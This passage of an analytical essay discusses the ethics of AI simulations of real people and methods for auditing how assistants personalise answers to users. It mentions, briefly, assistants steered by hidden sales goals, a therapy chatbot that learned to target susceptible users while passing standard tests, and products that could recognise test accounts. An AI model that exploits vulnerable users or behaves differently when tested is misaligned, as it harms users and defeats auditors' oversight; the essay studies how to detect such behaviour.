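These are strong protections, but participants still could not know what researchers would ask their simulations. During the interview, they could decline a question, and the AI interviewer had instructions not to press anyone who explicitly refused for privacy reasons. But a simulation that has to answer every question can guess what the participant withheld. To respect a refusal, the researchers would have to record it and block anyone from asking the simulation about that subject.

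Withdrawal has limits too. The team can delete a participant's transcript and stop using the simulation that depends on it. But the fine-tuned Qwen model learned from participants' interviews and answers, and removing one person's influence would probably require retraining it.

### Rehearsing a conversation with a real person

Doreen wants her former husband, Keith, to pay half the cost of Craig's wedding. To practise, she pastes four years of Keith's messages into the assistant and asks it to argue back as he would.

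In 2024 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed a principle for such "digital duplicates", by which they mean partial copies of real people that can act without their direct control. They consider a duplicate permissible if it meets five conditions:

- The person gives informed consent to its creation and continuing use, can inspect it before others use it, and can withdraw.
- It does at least a little good, by a standard that others could accept.
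- Anyone who deals with it knows that it is a duplicate.
- Someone takes appropriate steps to limit the risks.
- The situation doesn't call for the real person. A husband who is too busy to talk to his wife in the evenings should not send his duplicate.

Meeting all five conditions is enough to make a simulation permissible, but Danaher and Nyholm don't claim that every condition is always necessary. Doreen therefore can't use their principle to justify the rehearsal without Keith's consent, but his lack of consent doesn't prove that she is doing wrong.

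In a similar case, they ask why someone may throw darts at a picture of their boss in private but not build a duplicate of the boss for the same purpose. They answer that a duplicate requires much more personal data and is unlikely to stay private, because software is easy to copy. They expect limiting this kind of risk to be the hardest condition to meet.

Their answer applies to Keith's messages, but not to every rehearsal. If Doreen asks the assistant to play "a man who goes quiet when anyone mentions money", she is doing what she could do with a friend, and it would be strange to require Keith's permission. If she uploads his messages, she gives the provider things he wrote only to her. She may also be tempted to keep the simulation after the wedding and ask it why he left. The short description will probably do, because she is practising her own side of the conversation and needs a plausible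 opponent more than an exact copy.

The same reasoning would justify rehearsing how to ask a colleague for a favour, but not another of Young's *Star Trek* examples, in which a crew member simulates his colleagues for private fantasies, one of which is sexual.

### Simulations of the dead

Keith could object to being simulated if he found out, but Doreen's mother, Jean, cannot because she died in 2019. Several companies offer chatbots that imitate the dead. Tomasz Hollanek, an ethicist at the University of Cambridge, called the industry largely unregulated in an interview reported by Polskie Radio (2025).

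Danaher and Nyholm think that people should normally duplicate a dead person only if that person consented while alive. If the person did not consent, they suggest a waiting period, perhaps like the 70 years that copyright often lasts after an author's death. They allow exceptions, such as research on a public figure.

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024), in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, would permit more. They agree that companies should encourage people to give explicit consent before they die, but consider a ban on simulating relatives and friends unworkable, partly because companies could hardly verify consent. They suggest that a service ask the person who uploads the data, for example, whether the dead person ever talked about how they wanted to be remembered.

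Such questions might make Doreen think again, but they would do little to protect Jean from a careless relative, because the person answering them is the one who wants the chatbot. Consent is also hard to verify, but that is a better argument against demanding proof of consent than against respecting a refusal. People could register an objection while alive, and companies could check the register before building a chatbot of someone.

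Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska base their other proposals on three invented services. The first is a chatbot that speaks in the voice of a woman's grandmother. While the woman is cooking her grandmother's carbonara, the chatbot advises her to order one from a delivery company instead. She can delete her account but not the chatbot. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend that companies respectfully retire such chatbots on request or after long disuse.

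In the second, an eight-year-old talks to a simulation of his dead mother, which starts to describe meeting him in person. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would restrict these services to adults, because no company can show that the services don't harm children.

In the third scenario, a dying man secretly pays for 20 years of a chatbot of himself. His son ignores it and gets a stream of reminders, including emails from the chatbot. His daughter finds the conversations exhausting, but the company refuses to switch it off because its contract was with her father. To prevent this, Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska propose mutual consent, under which both the person simulated and the people meant to talk to the simulation must agree. They also recommend that the chatbot stay on its own platform and send no notifications elsewhere.

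The stories show how such services could go wrong but don't show how often they would, and Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska acknowledge that little is known about the effects on grieving adults. Mutual consent also leaves some family disputes unsettled. If Doreen wanted to talk to a simulated Jean and Alan hated the idea, the rule would let him refuse to use the chatbot but not stop her from using it.

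### Patients who can no longer decide

Suppose Alan has dementia caused by Parkinson's disease, gets pneumonia, and can't say whether he wants a ventilator. In many countries his wife would have to choose what he would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides this standard into the factual question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that the decision made for him ought to match. A computer could help only with the factual question.

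A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly only 68% of the time. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would use surveys to estimate a patient's preferences from characteristics such as age, religion and education. Critics objected that this would treat patients as typical members of a group instead of respecting their own reasons.

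In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) suggested fine-tuning a language model on a patient's own data, such as emails and social media posts, to predict the patient's treatment preferences. They hoped the model would predict these better than a relative could, reflect the patient's own values, and relieve relatives of some of the burden of deciding.

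Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, replied that a model's skill at predicting text is no more reason to expect it to predict medical wishes than skill at predicting the climate would be. A model's answer can also change with the wording or even the politeness of the question. Developers could build such a predictor in several reasonable ways that gave different answers for the same patient, and a doctor would have no principled way to choose between them.

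*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), which supports the proposal, accepts that wording matters but points out that it also influences human relatives and that developers can test for it. Nobody can check a prediction with a patient who has lost the capacity to decide, whether a relative or the model made it. But researchers can describe medical situations to people who still have capacity and compare their answers with the predictions of relatives and of the model.

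Two of the critics, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, have since helped build a prototype that uses somewhat different methods. It predicted people's choices correctly up to 70.6% of the time, about as often as relatives did in earlier studies. That figure alone doesn't show how much it learned about individuals, since always predicting the most common choice might be just as accurate.

Earp and colleagues also cite the 85% figure from Park and colleagues' 2024 study as evidence that models can predict people's values. But that figure is normalised accuracy, not the share of answers the simulations got right, and most people write little about ventilators in their emails.

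A predictor no more accurate than Alan's wife could still be useful as a second opinion. Suppose each is right about 70% of yes-or-no decisions, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and when they do, they will be right about 84% of the time (0.49 ÷ 0.58). When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the prediction gives no reason to overrule her. In practice they would share more mistakes than this calculation assumes, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that they are right.

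Sharadin's moral objection is that a system rewarded for accurate predictions may change people's preferences in ways that make them easier to predict, as video recommendations may do. The model can't change Alan's earlier wishes if it makes its first prediction after he has lost the capacity to decide. The danger is greater in another use that Earp and colleagues discuss, where the model drafts a patient's advance directive, the document that sets out their wishes for future treatment. The patient would approve or edit the draft, and might accept a suggestion they would never have made themselves.

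Sharadin would rather give people strong incentives to write advance directives. Someone who can consent to a predictor can usually also say which treatments they would refuse. But no directive covers every situation, so Alan might write down what he is sure of and allow a prediction for the rest. He could also exclude some of his data, since his online posts may misrepresent his values.

If Alan has left no instructions about a predictor, his silence is a weaker reason not to simulate him than Keith's is. Doreen can manage without a simulated Keith, but someone has to decide about Alan's ventilator, and doing without a predictor won't let him decide for himself. His wife might reasonably consult a prediction he never authorised, provided that it used only data he would have been willing to share with her and that she could reject it.

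### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

Even Park and colleagues' best-informed Claude simulations got more than a quarter of the survey answers wrong. Someone who questioned such a simulation of Doreen without her permission could learn private things about her from its correct answers and get a false picture of her from the rest. Greater accuracy wouldn't remove the need for her agreement, because a better simulation would reveal more about her even as it made fewer mistakes.

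Suppose an insurer asks a simulation of a customer whether she has started smoking again. If it correctly answers yes, it reveals something she chose not to tell the insurer. If it wrongly answers yes, she may pay more, and her denial will sound the same as a smoker's. The insurer can't tell which has happened. A probability would mislead the insurer less than a wrong yes, but it wouldn't make the question more acceptable.

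A simulation's mistakes can also do harm when only the user sees them. In Young's *Star Trek* example, the engineer later meets the real colleague and expects her to behave like the simulation, but she doesn't. Doreen might likewise be angry with Keith when they meet because of a refusal he never gave. When she rehearses, it would be safer to ask for several ways he might respond than for a single prediction.

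### What digital-replica laws cover

Lawmakers have responded mainly to fake voices and videos.

| Law or proposal | Whom it protects | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act, 2024 | The living, and the dead for at least ten years | Name, photograph, likeness and voice, including an imitation of the voice |
| New York's law on the dead, strengthened in December 2025 | Performers and other well-known people, for 40 years after death | Commercial use of their identity, including digital replicas of performers, without their heirs' consent |
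| Denmark's 2025 proposal | Everyone, until 50 years after death | Realistic digital imitations of someone's appearance or voice, shared publicly without consent |
| The US NO FAKES bill, 2025 version | The living, and the dead for up to 70 years | Highly realistic replicas of a voice or visual likeness |

The Danish government planned for its rules to take effect on 31 March 2026. New York refuses to enforce some contracts that let a company replace a performer's work with a digital replica but don't clearly describe the intended uses. The federal Take It Down Act prohibits sharing intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without consent. *Deepfakes and Beyond* (Kozlovski, 2025) called the act a critical first step.

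None of these measures targets a program that predicts someone's opinions in writing. A company that privately asked a simulation of Doreen about oven chips would not be copying her voice or face, though it might break a law on the commercial use of names if it quoted the simulation under her name in an advertisement.

Data protection law covers more of these cases, because the GDPR's rules on inferences also apply to a simulation's predictions about a living person. But the GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, which probably include Doreen's rehearsal. The assistant's provider still has duties in that case. The GDPR also doesn't protect the dead, though countries can add their own rules. Defamation law may help if someone passes on a false and damaging answer as the person's real view, but not if the answer is true.

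Lawmakers have reason to be cautious about banning simulation without consent. *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans* (2025) points out that the law rarely bans conduct that causes no physical or economic harm, partly because such bans seem paternalistic. The charge of paternalism is weaker when the person simulated never had a choice. A law could allow private role-play but require a company to get a named person's permission before selling simulations of their answers or using them to make decisions about that person.

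### Could a simulation have interests of its own?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried that an advanced AI might simulate human minds in such detail that the simulations were conscious. If it created huge numbers of them to study human psychology and then deleted them, it could do terrible harm even if no living person was hurt. We can't tell whether a simulation has experiences from how accurate its answers are. In Park and colleagues' study, a statistical model built from decision trees predicted survey answers about as well as the simulations built on Claude, and hardly anyone would think the decision trees felt anything. Conversely, an actor who plays Doreen badly is still conscious. Whether a system has experiences presumably depends on how it works inside, and philosophers and scientists disagree about what would be enough. A language model that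 plays Doreen does not reproduce the workings of her brain, so it is not the kind of simulation Bostrom had in mind. If the model did have experiences, Doreen's consent would not settle whether creating the simulation was wrong.

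## Can behaviour that depends on a user model be audited?

Laws on consent and manipulation protect Doreen only if someone can find out when an assistant breaks them. Suppose a consumer group suspects that the travel agency's assistant pushes expensive tickets on people worried about a relative. The group opens a new account, asks about flights to Calgary and gets sensible advice. The group learns very little from this, because the assistant has no evidence that the new customer is worried about anyone.

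### What a blank account misses

An assistant's answer y depends on the request x, the user model u and chance:

y ~ P(y | x, u)

Here u includes everything the system uses to adapt to the person, such as her stored profile, the estimate that forms in the model's activations, and any sales records the surrounding software uses. A blank account fixes most of this at one starting value, u₀. The group could send any number of requests from that account without learning how the assistant treats someone with Doreen's history.

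Nobody can test every possible user. Twenty yes-or-no traits, such as "has an ill relative" or "is short of money", make 1,048,576 (2²⁰) profiles. Testing a single request on all of them, at one test a second, would take twelve days. With forty traits, it would take about 35,000 years.

Sampling is far more practical. Suppose the assistant misbehaves towards 2% of users. The chance that n randomly drawn profiles include none of them is 0.98ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 149. So 149 profiles give a 95% chance of including at least one, however many traits each profile has.

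This assumes that the profiles resemble those of real users and that one test per profile reveals the behaviour. If the assistant misbehaves in only one in ten conversations with a targeted user, the group needs about 1,500 tests.

The group must also recognise the behaviour when it sees it. Encouraging someone to take drugs is plainly wrong, but a kind reply that mentions a flexible ticket looks harmless. The group could only detect the problem by comparing how often different customers get the suggestion. If worried customers get it in 6% of conversations and others in 4%, the group would need about 1,900 conversations with worried customers and as many with others for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

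Auditors have five main methods, which need very different kinds of access.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired-profile tests | Whether changing one detail changes the answer | Details nobody thought to vary | An ordinary account or paid access to the model |
| Simulated accounts | How the product behaves as a history builds up | Users unlike the invented ones | Many accounts and enough time |
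| Data donation | What real users' profiles and answers contain | What the same users would have been told under another profile | Volunteers' consent |
| Provider-run studies | Small effects across real traffic | Anything the provider doesn't look for or publish | The provider's data |
| Inspection of internals | Which cues or instructions influence an answer | How often this happens to real users | Weights, activations, code or logs |

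### The choice of cue changes the result

In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented applications. Applications with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names. A paired-profile test applies the same idea to an assistant. The auditor sends one request under two profiles that differ in a single respect, repeats each version to allow for chance, and compares the answers. Jiang and colleagues ran such a test by changing one sentence about a customer's money.

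The auditor has to choose how to convey the trait she is testing to the assistant. To test the effect of gender, she could state that the user is a woman, give the user a woman's name, or supply a woman's earlier conversations. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six such cues on seven language models. It used 1,666 questions on subjects such as health, salaries and personal conflicts, and looked for differences by gender, race and age in eight tasks. This gave 24 comparisons for each cue.

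Names placed in the developer's instructions made a significant difference in 1 of the 24 comparisons. A direct statement in the user's message did so in 20, and real people's past conversations, the most lifelike cue, did so in 9. An auditor who used only names would have cleared models that an auditor using only direct statements would have found biased in most of the comparisons.

Who got which answer also depended on the cue. Real conversations made a difference in 9 comparisons, and at least one other cue produced exactly the same pattern in only 2 of them. Models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users, but only when the prompt stated their age. Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may treat a direct statement as a request to personalise. If so, tests that use such statements exaggerate what happens to people who never mention their age or race. The result for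 real conversations is also uncertain, because the researchers used only five conversations per group and did not control their topics.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem using 14.8 million prompts and three models, including GPT-5.2. The way a prompt signalled race shaped the pattern of answers more than which race it signalled. The researchers measured how much each cue shifted the answers compared with having no cue. The shifts for Black and White users had a correlation of 0.98 when the same kind of cue signalled race, but the shifts from different kinds of cue for the same race had a correlation of only 0.66.

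A correlation of 0.98 doesn't rule out discrimination, because it would be the same even if one group got a slightly worse answer every time. But the gaps between groups also depended on the cue. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones.

### Names and ways of writing

Auditors often vary names because they are easy to change, but a name may be one of the weaker cues. Van Koevering and Field (2026, *It's How You Ask*) took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two ways. One version used features that linguists have found more often in women's language, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "lovely", and "we" instead of "I". The other was more direct. Replies to the first version were generally less formal and easier to read, and used shorter words.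 The differences varied between the four models tested and were weakest for the resignation letters, of which there were only 27.

The researchers then added an instruction to sign off with a common man's or woman's name. The name had almost no effect, but the effect of the writing style remained.

Simpler language isn't necessarily worse, especially in an email, so the experiment shows different treatment more clearly than it shows harm. The rewriting may also have changed the task in some requests. "Let's compose an email together" invites the model to collaborate, and in one example the model offered to help before giving a draft. However, human raters judged that 57 of 60 rewritten requests kept the original task.

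The model may have responded to the hedging without concluding that the writer was a woman. A man who hedges would presumably get the same plain reply. Similarly, a user who has just asked about budgets may get a lower salary recommendation, whoever they are. An audit that varies only the user's name would miss both effects, although both could disadvantage a group whose members hedge or ask about budgets more often.

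### Situated interaction auditing

Auditors can't easily compare their results because they use so many different cues and measures. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common design called situated interaction auditing, which tests how a model treats the person it is talking to. Traditional audits test how a model judges someone it reads about, such as a job applicant, so they could miss a model that assesses women's applications fairly but gives women vaguer career advice than it gives men.

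Cues about the user include names and other surface markers, writing style and dialect, and stated identity. An audit should vary these cues while keeping the content of the request the same, and should use cues that occur in real conversations. It should test them separately and together, follow realistic conversations where possible, and measure several features of the answer. These could include tone, vocabulary, which facts the answer leaves out, whether the facts it states change with the user, and any figure it recommends. Auditors should choose the measures beforehand, because someone who tries fifty will probably find a difference in a few by chance.

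Their own trial used Chilean names associated with high or low social status. Three models answered requests for advice in nine areas, and most overall differences were small and not significant. The clearest differences were in advice about work. GPT-4o mini was more positive towards people with high-status names by 0.48 standard deviations, so a typical reply to them was more positive than about 68% of replies to people with low-status names. Qwen-2.5 was more positive towards people with low-status names, and the newer Qwen-3.6 showed no significant difference in tone.

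The researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons across all the areas, models and measures, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The trial also used only names and single messages, so much of the proposed design remains untested. Still, the results suggest that auditors have to test each model separately, since a bias found in one may be reversed in another.

### Real users and invented ones

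Most tests of language models use no user profile. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) examined what such offline tests miss. They paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 set questions into their own accounts, and also sent the questions repeatedly to the same models without any user information.

Real users got much more varied answers than the offline tests produced. When asked to recommend companies, the models suggested Tesla 93% of the time in the offline tests but 35% in users' accounts. On one multiple-choice medical question, users between them received all four answers. The researchers had picked factual questions that the models already answered inconsistently, so this doesn't show how often personalisation changes a factual answer.

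Some of the variety may also come from instructions and features that the chat apps add, rather than from the users' profiles. Volunteers could help separate the two by sending each question twice, once with memory on and once with it off, in random order. This would also fill the main gap in data donation, which normally shows what the assistant told someone but not what it would have told her without her profile.

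Wang and colleagues also simulated users in three ways, by giving the model randomly chosen past conversations, past conversations relevant to the question, or a written description of a person. Descriptions tended to produce the most varied answers, often more varied than those real users got, so an audit that relied on them could exaggerate personalisation. But simulated users did reveal behaviour that offline tests missed. With random past conversations added, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer that it had not given in ten offline attempts on 23% of 514 exam questions.

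With a simulated account, an auditor can go further than pasting in a description of a user. The auditor opens an account in the real product, talks to the assistant for weeks as an invented person, and lets it build its own memory. Another AI could do most of the talking, but it may be a poor judge of the results. In *Offscript*, Clark, Bai and Mitra (2025) had GPT-5 Mini look for cases where a chatbot broke a user's standing instructions. It flagged at least one violation for about 85% of the 65 sets of instructions. Two human experts reviewed the flagged conversations, and both saw a real violation in only 22% of them. In one false alarm, the instructions asked for Australian spelling, but the AI auditor had explicitly told the chatbot to reproduce American spellings.

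AI judges are also bad at predicting what people will like. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four models could predict which parts of personalised research reports satisfied real users. None did better than always giving the most common answer. So although an auditor can use AI to run thousands of conversations, people should judge the doubtful ones.

Using real accounts would also make an audit harder to cheat, because ordinary customers donate their conversations only after having them. A company could recognise test accounts and treat them well, as Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions when their software detected a test.

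But donors are usually few and may not be typical users. If an assistant targeted a random 2% of users, there would be a 73% chance that the 65 people whose notes Dash and colleagues analysed included at least one of them. If targeted users are half as likely to volunteer as everyone else, researchers need roughly 300 donors instead of 149. ChatGPT's memory summary is also incomplete, so donors may be unable to share the part of the profile that affected an answer.

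### What OpenAI found when it changed users' names

A provider can run paired tests on real user requests. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers took the opening messages of ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and generated new replies as if the user had a different name. The dataset had 1.1 million distinct messages covering 66 common tasks, and the researchers tested six models. They then used GPT-4o to assess whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype.

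Chance alone would produce some such pairs. Suppose a request for project ideas gets teaching ideas half the time and engineering ideas half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get teaching ideas and the man will get engineering ideas, and in another quarter the reverse will happen. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of the second kind of pair from the rate of the first.

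The remaining rate was below 0.1% of reply pairs for randomly chosen English requests. It was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, exceeded 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of replies by gender or race.

On GPT-4o mini, harmful stereotypes were about twice as common when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from custom instructions, a profile that users write themselves. This may be because the custom instructions came with a warning to the model that the profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests. Outsiders could imitate custom instructions through OpenAI's paid developer access, but they could not reproduce the memory feature exactly, so they would probably have underestimated the problem.

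These results about names are reassuring, but later experiments suggest names have less effect than other cues. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect differences due to writing style or topic. It also covers only the first message, because a different reply might have led the user to write something else next. GPT-4o's judgements matched people's closely for gender (a correlation of 0.86) but poorly for stereotypes about Hispanic users (0.34). Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the study on the same private messages. OpenAI still listed a first-person fairness evaluation in its 2026 report on GPT-5.6.

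Only a provider can easily run the more informative experiment, which withholds the profile from a small, random share of real requests. The provider would then have to compare results for many kinds of user as well as the overall averages, because a model that misbehaves towards 2% of users and treats everyone else properly changes the average by at most two percentage points. This is how the therapy chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues could learn to target susceptible users and still pass standard tests.

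### Looking inside the system

An auditor with access to a model's weights can look for internal signals of a trait and then change them. Van Koevering and Field trained probes on a small Llama model. The probes identified the style of a request with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the sign-off name with 71.7%. But a probe may only be detecting wording, and the two styles in this study were designed to differ in wording.

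The researchers also replaced the model's activations for one version of a request with those for the other, one layer at a time, and measured how its next-word predictions changed. Replacements in the early layers had the largest effects. The model's output therefore depends on these activations, but replacing activations in the first few layers is close to replacing the words themselves, so the result does not show that the model used a concept of gender. Such methods are more useful for suggesting which paired tests to run than for proving discrimination.

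An auditor may learn more from the software around the model. Anyone who could read the instructions in Jiang and colleagues' experiment would have found the hidden sales goal at once. The reason for Doreen's ticket suggestion is even further from the model, in the program that picked the evening. To find it, an auditor would need the program's code, or a log of when the program made each suggestion and what information it had about the customer.

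### Auditing without exposing users

Auditors need realistic user profiles, which privacy rules are meant to protect. The large public collections of chatbot conversations mostly lack information about who the users were, and Abeliuk and colleagues warn that collecting it could make people identifiable. Removing names offers limited protection, since language models can often work out who wrote a text.

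Wang and colleagues want providers to give researchers either anonymised profiles or synthetic ones that follow the same overall patterns as real profiles. Synthetic profiles are safer, but because they reproduce common patterns, they may leave out the unusual combination of traits that triggers the bad behaviour.

Another way is for an outside auditor to write the test and the provider to run it on real profiles, giving the auditor only totals. Eloundou and colleagues took a similar approach to private chats. They used GPT-4o to do the analysis, published only general findings, and showed human raters only conversations that were already public. The provider would have less control over what the test could find if an outsider chose the questions. The auditor would still need a way to check that the provider had run the test honestly, for example by planting a few profiles whose results are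 already known.

Totals can hide how a small group is treated, because a provider may refuse to report separately on groups so small that their members could be identified. This is less of a problem for the largest assistants. Two per cent of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users is 24 million people, and a single figure for all of them would identify nobody. At a travel agency with 5,000 customers, two per cent is 100 people, and breaking that group down by health and income could identify individual customers.

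### What the law gives auditors

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers some access to the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. By January 2027 OpenAI must meet extra duties, such as assessing and reducing ChatGPT's risks to minors, mental well-being and fundamental rights. It must also pay for independent audits of its compliance.

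*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two ways for outside researchers to get data. Under Article 40(4), researchers whom the authorities have vetted can request internal data to study such risks. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to investigate Google's AI summaries. Article 40(12) covers a wider range of researchers but gives them only data that is publicly accessible on the service. That data is of little use here because normally only Doreen can see the answers the assistant gives her.

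It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the rules cover. The designation concerns a search engine, and many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, but this is unsettled. The DSA will also require OpenAI to publish a repository of its advertisements that gives the main criteria used to target particular groups. Researchers could use it to check who was meant to see the advertisement for compression stockings, but not to check the assistant's own advice.

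The travel agency is far too small for these rules, and they don't apply in Hull anyway.

American audit laws were written for other problems. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that will require annual independent audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, but it mainly addresses severe risks to the public, so an auditor might never examine how a model adapts to individual users. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. These audits compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races, which works for a yes-or-no decision but not for a page of career advice. Neither law gives independent researchers a right to an assistant's data.

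### Which behaviours an auditor can find

Outsiders can already audit an assistant for differences in how it treats users, as long as they can imitate the trait involved and measure the difference in its answers. The consumer group could test whether the assistant tells customers who seem poor about direct flights. It should convey poverty in several ways, including realistic past conversations, and report the result for each. If the difference appears only when a customer says outright that she is poor, the group shouldn't claim that the assistant treats all poor customers this way.

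The effects of long-term memory are harder to imitate, but volunteers could measure them without the provider's help by switching memory on and off. A few hundred volunteers would be enough to find a large effect. Finding a small effect, such as an assistant suggesting a ticket 6% of the time instead of 4%, takes thousands of conversations and is easier for a provider.

Outsiders may find serious misconduct towards a small group, but they can't easily rule it out. A test with 149 realistic profiles may find nothing even if the assistant is mistreating 1% of its users. A provider can search far more conversations and look for groups that nobody had thought of. A regulator would therefore do better to require that search and have someone independent check it than to rely on outside tests.

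If a model forms an estimate of the user but never writes it down, and the estimate never affects an answer, it leaves no trace outside the model. For closed models such as ChatGPT, only the provider and people it gives access to can look inside the model for such an estimate, and the methods for doing so are unreliable.

Doreen's ticket is the hardest case for an outsider to judge, because every sentence she read was true and the same suggestion would have been unobjectionable on another evening. It could be one of the easier cases for an auditor with the agency's records, because the logs would show whether the software chose evenings when customers were upset, and the code might contain an explicit rule for doing so.
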